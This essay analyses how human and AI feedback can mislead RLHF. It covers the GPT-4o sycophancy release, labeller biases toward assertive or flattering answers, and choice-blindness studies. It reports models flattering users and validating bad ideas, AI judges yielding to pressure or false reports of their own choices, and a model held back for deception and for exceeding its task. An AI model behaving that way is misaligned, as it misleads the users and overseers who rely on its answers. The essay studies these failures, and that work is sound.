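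The exact cause is still uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's account is more tentative and gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Both the reward and the message may have contributed.

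### Four checks before release

OpenAI describes four kinds of check on a new version.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Spot checks by internal experts | Extended use by experienced model designers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
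| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed to the user test |
| Small A/B test | Reactions of a small number of ChatGPT users | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

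None of the checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The three favourable results out of four were weaker evidence than they seemed. The offline and safety evaluations did not test for sycophancy. The A/B test partly repeated the error in training because it counted thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. More thumbs-up would show that the training had worked, whether or not the answers were better.

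### Many quick reactions against a few experts

The metrics and the expert testers' doubts were both based on human judgement. The metrics added up quick reactions from many users, often to a single answer. The experts were far fewer, but they spent significant time with the model and knew the Model Spec well. OpenAI acknowledges that the experts' work also involves "judgment and taste".

As with labellers, adding more users reduces random error but not a bias they share. If a flattering version wins 52% of 10,000 side-by-side choices, the margin of error is about one percentage point. That is good evidence that users prefer the flattering version, but the test doesn't measure whether its answers are good for them.

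Users in the test accurately reported what they liked, but OpenAI mistakenly treated their liking as a sign that the model was better. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment may please someone the first time and annoy them by the twentieth, and a rating of one answer cannot show that change. Return visits are measured over a longer period, but they also favoured HH.

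The complaints after the release came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", so they weren't a representative sample either and don't show that most people disliked the update. They were useful for their examples. Anyone could read the reply about the cereal cafe and see that it was bad advice.

### What the testers said

According to OpenAI, some hands-on testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

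Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account from OpenAI's. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said HH felt off. The reporters describe the version as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Some staff therefore probably had a more specific concern than OpenAI's account suggests. Both accounts could be accurate if that concern never reached the formal test results.

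A specific warning is much easier to check than a vague one. If a tester says that the model praises bad ideas, a colleague can give 50 bad ideas to the old and new versions and compare the answers. If a tester says only that the model feels off, the colleague first has to work out what to look for.

OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

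### Should testers' doubts count for more?

OpenAI concluded that spot checks should carry more weight in release decisions. The programmer Simon Willison agreed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a blog post named after OpenAI's account, he wrote that OpenAI's "biggest miss" was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects is more cautious, noting that models often feel odd, that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

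The GPT-4o failure cannot settle this disagreement, because it is only one of four possible outcomes of a vague warning.

| | The company holds the update back | The company releases it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is correct | Users never meet the fault, and the company may never confirm it | The failure becomes public, as with GPT-4o |
| The warning is a false alarm | A good update arrives late, and the delay may look wise | The release goes well, and people forget the warning |

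Outsiders mostly hear about correct warnings that a company ignored. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5. If they also feel uneasy about 19 of the 95 sound updates, 4 of their 23 warnings are correct, or 17%. If they feel uneasy about only 5 of the sound updates, 4 of their 9 warnings are correct, or 44%. In both cases they have an 80% chance of warning about a faulty update such as HH, so the warning about HH doesn't indicate how often OpenAI's testers are right when they warn about an update.

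Warnings that are usually wrong can still be worth heeding. Holding an update back is worthwhile when p × C is greater than D, where p is the probability that the warning is correct, C is the harm from a faulty release and D is the harm from a delay. At 17%, a faulty release would have to do about six times as much harm as a delay. That seems plausible for a change to a chatbot's personality, which can usually wait a few weeks. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, but the cases suggest how much harm a badly behaved model can do.

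A company can also investigate further before it decides. Testers could save the exchanges that bothered them, and colleagues could look for the same pattern in other conversations. This is less disruptive than a long delay, so it is worth doing even when few warnings turn out to be correct.

The incident is at least as good a reason to build better tests as it is to give testers' impressions more weight. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests. Such a test might have turned testers' unease into a number that managers could weigh against users' ratings. However, people can only write tests for faults they have thought of, so hands-on testing is still useful for finding unexpected faults.

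### A record of warnings

To find out how often its testers are right, a company would need to keep a record for every version they try, including the ones that turn out well:

- **Before the decision:** each tester's estimate of the chance of a serious fault, with examples, written before seeing the metrics or other testers' opinions.
- **At the decision:** the metrics, the choice made and the reasons for it.
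- **Afterwards:** whether a serious fault appeared within a fixed period, by criteria set in advance and judged by someone who does not know what the testers predicted.

Versions that OpenAI holds back are harder to assess because the public never uses them. The company could partly make up for this by running its newer sycophancy tests on old versions of GPT-4o, including unreleased ones.

Even a careful record of testers' warnings would take years to become informative if it covered only major releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If testers had warned about three of them and been right once, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from 1% to 91%. But engineers produced many versions for the April update, and a handful reached the A/B test. Having testers judge all of that handful would provide more cases.

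### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and might let volunteers try some versions early.

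GG, the version OpenAI had just restored, was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI thus again accepted a known behavioural fault to keep measured gains.

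OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published that August, describes how the company began scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The results from real conversations are more convincing, because training on sycophancy scores may partly explain the improvement on the fixed test. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

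An update in August 2026 reveals more than the added test for a known fault about how OpenAI now treats a warning that conflicts with its other evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. In these, 9.9% of the new model's messages broke safety policy, compared with 3.3% of its predecessor's. The company released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

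As in April 2025, results from real users outweighed a warning from inside the company. But this time the warning was a measurement, and the online experiments tested for bad responses rather than answers that users liked, so the experiments are better evidence than thumbs ratings. However, conversations about self-harm are probably a small share of ordinary use, so an experiment would have to be very large to detect a moderate increase in bad responses. The discussion of the regression does not give the size of the experiments.

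By September 2026, OpenAI also had tests that could stop a model before the company's staff used it widely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations", which check whether a model behaves as intended, followed by a period of restricted use.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. The company had named deception in its 2025 promise, so this is good evidence that it now stops launches over behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop a launch over vague warnings, because deception and exceeding instructions are specific faults that testers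 can describe and count in tests.

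## Labellers who reward confidence over accuracy

The ChatGPT users whose ratings helped to make GPT-4o flattering were reacting quickly, often to a single answer. Paid labellers have instructions and more time, but they can also reward an answer for how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether an overall score reflects the faults that matter, and whether people miss false statements when the tone is confident. The models they used, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The habits of the people judging them have probably changed less.

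### How an assertive tone hid errors

The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some crowdworkers scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Other workers checked the same answers for ten kinds of error, such as going off topic or stating something false. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

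Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score by 0.95 points, ignoring a formatting requirement by 0.76, irrelevance by 0.60 and repetition by 0.53. A factual error lowered it by only 0.35, and misrepresenting information from the request by 0.21. The penalty for the wrong format was about twice the penalty for a factual error. Many of the workers who gave overall scores may not have noticed the errors, because they had no instruction to look anything up, so the smaller penalty doesn't mean that people care little about the truth.

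In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 answers with hidden instructions that changed the style. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

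| Style of the answer | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about eleven times as many errors in those answers as the workers did. In the cautious answers, the researchers found less than twice as many as the workers. Complex language made little difference to how many errors the workers reported.

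The researchers' percentages come from at most about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The fall in the workers' figures, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is less likely to be chance because the workers checked several times as many answers.

More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply come across as more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treated this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

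Workers' overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when they looked for those errors first. Developers could therefore ask labellers to check facts before they choose an answer. But the workers in the table were already given a list of errors and told to use Google or Wikipedia, and they still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

### Length and flattery

Longer answers often contain more information, so preferring them can be reasonable. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. This finding doesn't establish how much of that preference was for padding rather than information.

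In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or flattery, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority choice for each pair with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

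The models chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features in the study, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated version (average correlation -0.12), while a strong reward model favoured it (0.36). The reward models had learned from public preference data in which some of these features were more common in the chosen answers. For example, when only one of two answers used a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time.

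The researchers tested for a preference for flattery using prompts that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time, while the AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is about ten percentage points, so people could modestly favour or disfavour flattery.

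Other evidence suggests that labellers do lean towards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and others, which found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Both findings can be right, because the flattery in the controlled pairs was heavy ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), and people may dislike that but still favour quiet agreement.

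Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labellers favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they are then more likely to share its mistake. They have not tested this, but it could apply to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, which came from people judging answers to their own messages.

They also think their analysis supports AI feedback based on explicit rules, which need not inherit labellers' biases. But in Bharadwaj and colleagues' results, all three AI judges favoured flattery more than people did. Newer judges may do better, but a developer who switches to AI feedback to avoid sycophancy should test the judge for it first.

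### How training enlarges a small leaning

Suppose labellers would split evenly between a confident answer and a cautious one, but a slight bias raises the confident answer's share to 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(53/47) = 0.12.

How far reinforcement learning amplifies this leaning depends on lambda, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of the confident answer by

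exp(reward gap/lambda).

If the starting model gives each answer half the time and lambda is 1, the trained model gives the confident answer 53% of the time, the same rate at which labellers chose it. With lambda at 0.1, the odds of the confident answer rise by a factor of exp(1.2) = 3.3, and its share becomes 77%. At 0.05, its share becomes 92%. A three-point bias in the labels can thus grow to 27 or 42 points in the model, although real training only approximates this ideal solution.

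The effect also depends on the starting model. If it gives the confident answer only 1% of the time, a factor of 3.3 raises that to about 3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that gives the correct answer with high probability, whatever the user believes, therefore has little sycophancy to amplify.

Researchers tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model agree with the mistake more often on questions where agreement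 had scored higher, and correct the user more often on the rest.

Optimisation thus strengthened whichever leaning the reward model already had. But the experiment did not trace those leanings to particular labels, and a reward model might also favour a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one.

Correcting one bias can make another problem worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with a penalty for long answers. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop.

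The researchers argue that the training pressure moved from length to confidence, partly because a model can shorten an answer by dropping its doubts. That fits the results, but most of the harm came from lower accuracy, and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out what was true. Without the length penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't support the earlier suspicion that RLHF by itself makes models more assertive, although RLHF with a different reward model might.

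Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. The researchers recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward and then measuring its length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

### What labellers believe the system can do

A label can also depend on what the labeller expects the system to do next. Suppose a self-driving car can take a quick route beside a cliff or a slower one away from it. The quick route is better for a car that steers perfectly, but dangerous for one that sometimes drifts.

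*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect labels. Some participants first saw a video of a simulated car driving safely, others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

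Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there are no ties, a random person who saw the crash would be more cautious than one who saw the safe drive about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The result is suggestive, but the researchers analysed only 138 of the 259 participants and used only answers given with extreme confidence. They excluded most of the others because of attention and quality checks. The crash may also have made people more worried about accidents in general, without changing what they believed about this car.

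A simulation showed how labellers' mistaken beliefs can affect results. An agent moved around a grid with a goal and two cliffs, and artificial labellers assumed that a certain share of its moves were random. When none of its moves were random, labels based on the correct belief led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when the labellers assumed that half were. When half its moves were random, the correct belief led to an average return of -7.36, compared with -8.45 when the labellers assumed that none were. But when 10% of its moves were random, labellers who assumed that none were produced a better result than those who assumed the correct rate.

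Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's limits or showing them its recent behaviour. Nobody in the study judged text, but the idea could also apply to people who do. A labeller who thinks a chatbot has checked its facts may take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. Once they know that it often guesses, they may prefer an answer that admits doubt.

### Could stress change the labels?

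Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that labels may also change with a labeller's state of mind. They suggest that labellers under sustained strain, such as from reading about violence or abuse, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation before any practical advice. A model trained on their labels might then respond to distressed users in the same way.

This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data from labellers. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. Its numbers are also illustrative. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer in those labels by 15 percentage points, the overall shift is 0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points, which turns an even split into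 the 53% in the earlier example.

The paper distinguishes this shift from a second problem, which is that labellers who share an employer and working conditions may make similar judgements. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. This correlation makes estimates less precise, but it doesn't enlarge the three-point shift, which would remain even if all 1,000 worked independently.

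The proposed audit counts phrases of validation in models' answers and measures how much comfort they offer relative to practical advice, among other features, across 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3 8B. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in that model's preference training, so the pilot could not show that stressed labellers caused any difference between the stages. The paper presents the pilot only as a test of whether its measures work.

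Testing the most direct prediction, that labellers favour validation more as they see more distressing material, requires records that only companies and their vendors hold. An experiment would provide better evidence. Subject to ethical review, researchers could randomly assign labellers to distressing or neutral material and have everyone judge the same pairs before and afterwards. Without random assignment, labels might change because the prompts had changed.

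Even a clear effect would be open to interpretation. A labeller who has spent hours reading about grief may have lost perspective, or may understand what a grieving user needs better than a fresh labeller does.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

The usual method of training a reward model assumes that all labels are equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed in May 2026 to vary this with a rationality parameter, beta:

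P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-beta(r_A - r_B))).

Suppose A is accurate and scores one point more than B, which is confident but wrong. Under the formula, the probability that a labeller chooses A is 73% when beta is 1 and 55% when beta is 0.2. If the labeller chooses B, the label shifts the scores in B's favour in proportion to beta × P, where P is the predicted probability of choosing A. This product is 1 × 0.73 = 0.73 at the higher beta and 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 at the lower one, so the suspect label has about 15% as much influence when beta is 0.2.

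An AI judge estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a higher estimate gives that label a lower beta. The estimate needs to concern the chosen answer and not just the question. If 75 of 100 labellers choose B and beta is 1 for everyone, B ends up 1.1 points ahead. Lowering beta to 0.2 for everyone puts B 5.5 points ahead, because the same votes imply a larger gap when beta is lower. But if only the 75 labels for B get the lower beta, A ends up about 0.7 points ahead, even though most labellers chose B.

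Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions about well-known errors of reasoning. In the most famous, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on simulated labels, usually with three out of four favouring the biased answer. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

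| Share of biased labels | Correct with beta fixed at 1 | Correct with variable beta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model trained with variable beta on three-quarters biased labels did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness. On a second set of only 21 test questions, the method beat the untrained model by 8.3 percentage points, but the difference was not significant.

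The gains depended on how reliably the AI judge could pick out the biased answer. For the 21 kinds of bias where it did so more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with fixed beta. For the four where it was little better than guessing, accuracy rose by one point at most. The experiments included no real labellers and did not test preferences for confident, long or flattering answers.

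The main objection is that someone must decide which judgements count as biased, and people made that decision here too. The datasets came with correct or least biased answers. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each kind of bias to find where the AI judge tended to score answers the wrong way round, then reversed its scores. They acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret people's choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason poorly.

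That is a good defence for the Linda question, which probability theory settles. It is weaker for length and flattery, because some users do want a detailed or kind answer. A confident false statement is closer to the Linda case because someone can check it, but a developer who has checked it can correct the label directly without estimating the labeller's bias. In the example with 100 labellers, the method let 25 people outvote 75. That is an improvement if the 75 had missed an error, but if they wanted a different kind of answer, the developer has replaced their preference with the AI judge's.

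## An experiment with swapped choices: what labellers fail to notice

Some developers ask labellers to explain their choices in writing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which 44% of annotations have written explanations. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators wrote one to three sentences about each choice, and the researchers used these explanations only for auditing and quality control. Asking for explanations works best if people can accurately report what they chose and why. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their stated choice for another, gives reason to doubt that they always can.

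### Faces and moral opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected instead.

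Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% including those they mentioned afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde woman, while others still described the face they had chosen. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the explanations given after a swap just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

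Participants had no reason to expect a trick, and Johansson and colleagues thought most would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. But people also overestimate how much they would notice without a warning. 84% of the participants who missed every swap believed they would have caught one.

Most people care little which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tested moral opinions instead in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should.

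Participants spotted 41% of the reversals immediately, but 69% of participants accepted at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just stated. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but they missed 31% of reversals even when they had chosen either end of the scale.

### Fifty labellers and 200 swaps

Wu (2026) applied the method to preference data in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty crowdworkers from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or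 indicate whether this one had been A or B.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. AI raters, with some manual checking, sorted the written justifications by comparing them with both answers.

| What the justification did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
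| Described the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Was too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, but the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised the swapped answer for its "specific and accurate information".

Fifty people is a small sample, and all 18 objections came from 11 of them. Someone who notices one swap is more likely to notice the next, so the 200 trials provide less information than 200 independent ones. Allowing for this widens the margin of error from about four percentage points to five or six, but the rate of objection is still low. It is unknown whether trained labellers would object as rarely.

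Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, which is close to the 87% for faces and well above the 59% for moral opinions. This is plausible because they had no personal stake in the AI answers and had only just read them.

### Noticing without objecting

People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when the participant did not mention the swap.

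When the choices were between colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. With black-and-white faces, they identified only 29%. Many of those who had kept quiet said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, the computer had made an error or the swaps were part of the experiment.

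The memory test may overstate how much people noticed at the time, because they could guess or work out the answer afterwards. It still shows that a person's silence is poor evidence that they missed the swap, and that the share of people who noticed but said nothing depends heavily on the material.

The two studies also counted noticed swaps differently. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as noticing, while Wu required an explicit objection. If all 69 justifications that described the original answer met the looser standard, Wu's participants noticed 87 of the 200 swaps, or 43.5%. Nine of the 39 people who never objected also described the swaps in a questionnaire after the task. The 91% is therefore best understood as the share of swaps that people did not object to, which may be much higher than the share they failed to notice.

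Whether labellers miss a swap or notice it and stay silent matters for the remedy, although Wu considers the difference immaterial because the same false label stays in the data either way. A button marked "I didn't choose this" could help people who notice a swap but hesitate to complain, but not people who don't notice it.

### AI judges and false reports of their choices

To see whether AI judges would do better, Wu had fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, judge 200 pairs from the same dataset and give reasons. Wu then falsely told each model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation.

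Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the message acknowledged the model's real choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. That figure covers thirteen models and excludes two others, for which a coding error had combined the pressure with a false report of the choice. Automated pipelines don't normally include such challenges, but an auditor might tell a judge that its label looks wrong, and the judge will probably agree whether or not it is.

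Wu also tested whether the models relied on their written reasons to recognise a false report. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The increase was significant in only four of the fifteen models, although the abstract presents DeepSeek-R1's jump as the general result. In one model the rate fell, and six still rejected nearly every false report.

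The models also accepted false reports more often when their original preference contradicted the dataset's human label. Wu called such preferences "weak", but disagreeing with the label is little evidence of how sure the model was.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes the opposite error. A model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick with it irrationally, but this bias largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. An auditor who wants a fresh judgement should therefore ask again in a new conversation, without showing the first label or expressing an opinion.

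In Cetoli's *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), whenever one of 19 open models wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been replaced. Some gave an innocent explanation instead, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

These explanations resemble the reasons people gave for choices they had not made. But accurate reports were unusually difficult in this test, because the software kept replacing words while the model tried to explain. One model wrote that "lantern is replaced with lantern".

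### Swapped labels in training data

Wu's third experiment examined what happens when false labels reach a reward model. Wu randomly reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the training data, which had 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs. The test data were 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

The experiment measured the reward model's accuracy, or how often it gave the human-preferred answer the higher score, and its reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. According to a fitted curve, reversing 16.3% of labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. For Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion, it took 32.6%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 with 30%.

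The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose 95% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, which implies a gap of ln(95/5) = 2.9 between their scores. Reversing 16.3% of the labels at random reduces A's share to

0.95 × 0.837 + 0.05 × 0.163 = 0.80,

and the gap to ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.4. The gap is about half as large, but A still has the higher score. Random reversals don't change which answer is ahead until they reach half of all labels, although they make it harder for a model to learn this from limited data.

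Accuracy therefore stays stable partly because the ranking has survived. A smaller margin is also less harmful than it sounds if all the gaps shrink by the same proportion. Halving every reward has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a developer could compensate by halving the penalty.

With only 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels, though most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, so random errors in the labels had strengthened a systematic bias in the model.

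When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared in both models, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If it holds up, this result would be worrying, because people probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. It is also surprising, since a false label should shift the scores most when it contradicts a large gap. The pattern needs confirmation on another dataset.

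Wu also tested whether reward models trained on partly reversed labels chose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from sets of up to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Using a clean model to pick answers raised this score by 0.335, while using the model with half its labels reversed gave effectively no gain. Yet every reward model's own scores for its picks rose as it had more answers to choose from.

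Both results at 50% are expected. Labels reversed at random half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 random numbers is usually greater than the highest of four. The practical warning still holds, because a developer who watches only the reward model's own score would see it rise even if the model had learned nothing. The experiment does not show how people would have rated the selected answers, because the only grader was another reward model.

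A comparison with models trained on the original labels could detect even 10% corruption, but developers rarely have the known-clean version of their data that this requires.

### Why 91% is not an error rate

Wu combines the three experiments to argue that people's preferences depend on how researchers ask for them, that AI judges have similar weaknesses, and that the usual accuracy tests will not reveal the resulting damage. The argument is weakest where it infers false labels from unnoticed swaps. Participants made their choices before the swap, so the swap could not have made those choices wrong, and working pipelines don't deliberately swap labels.

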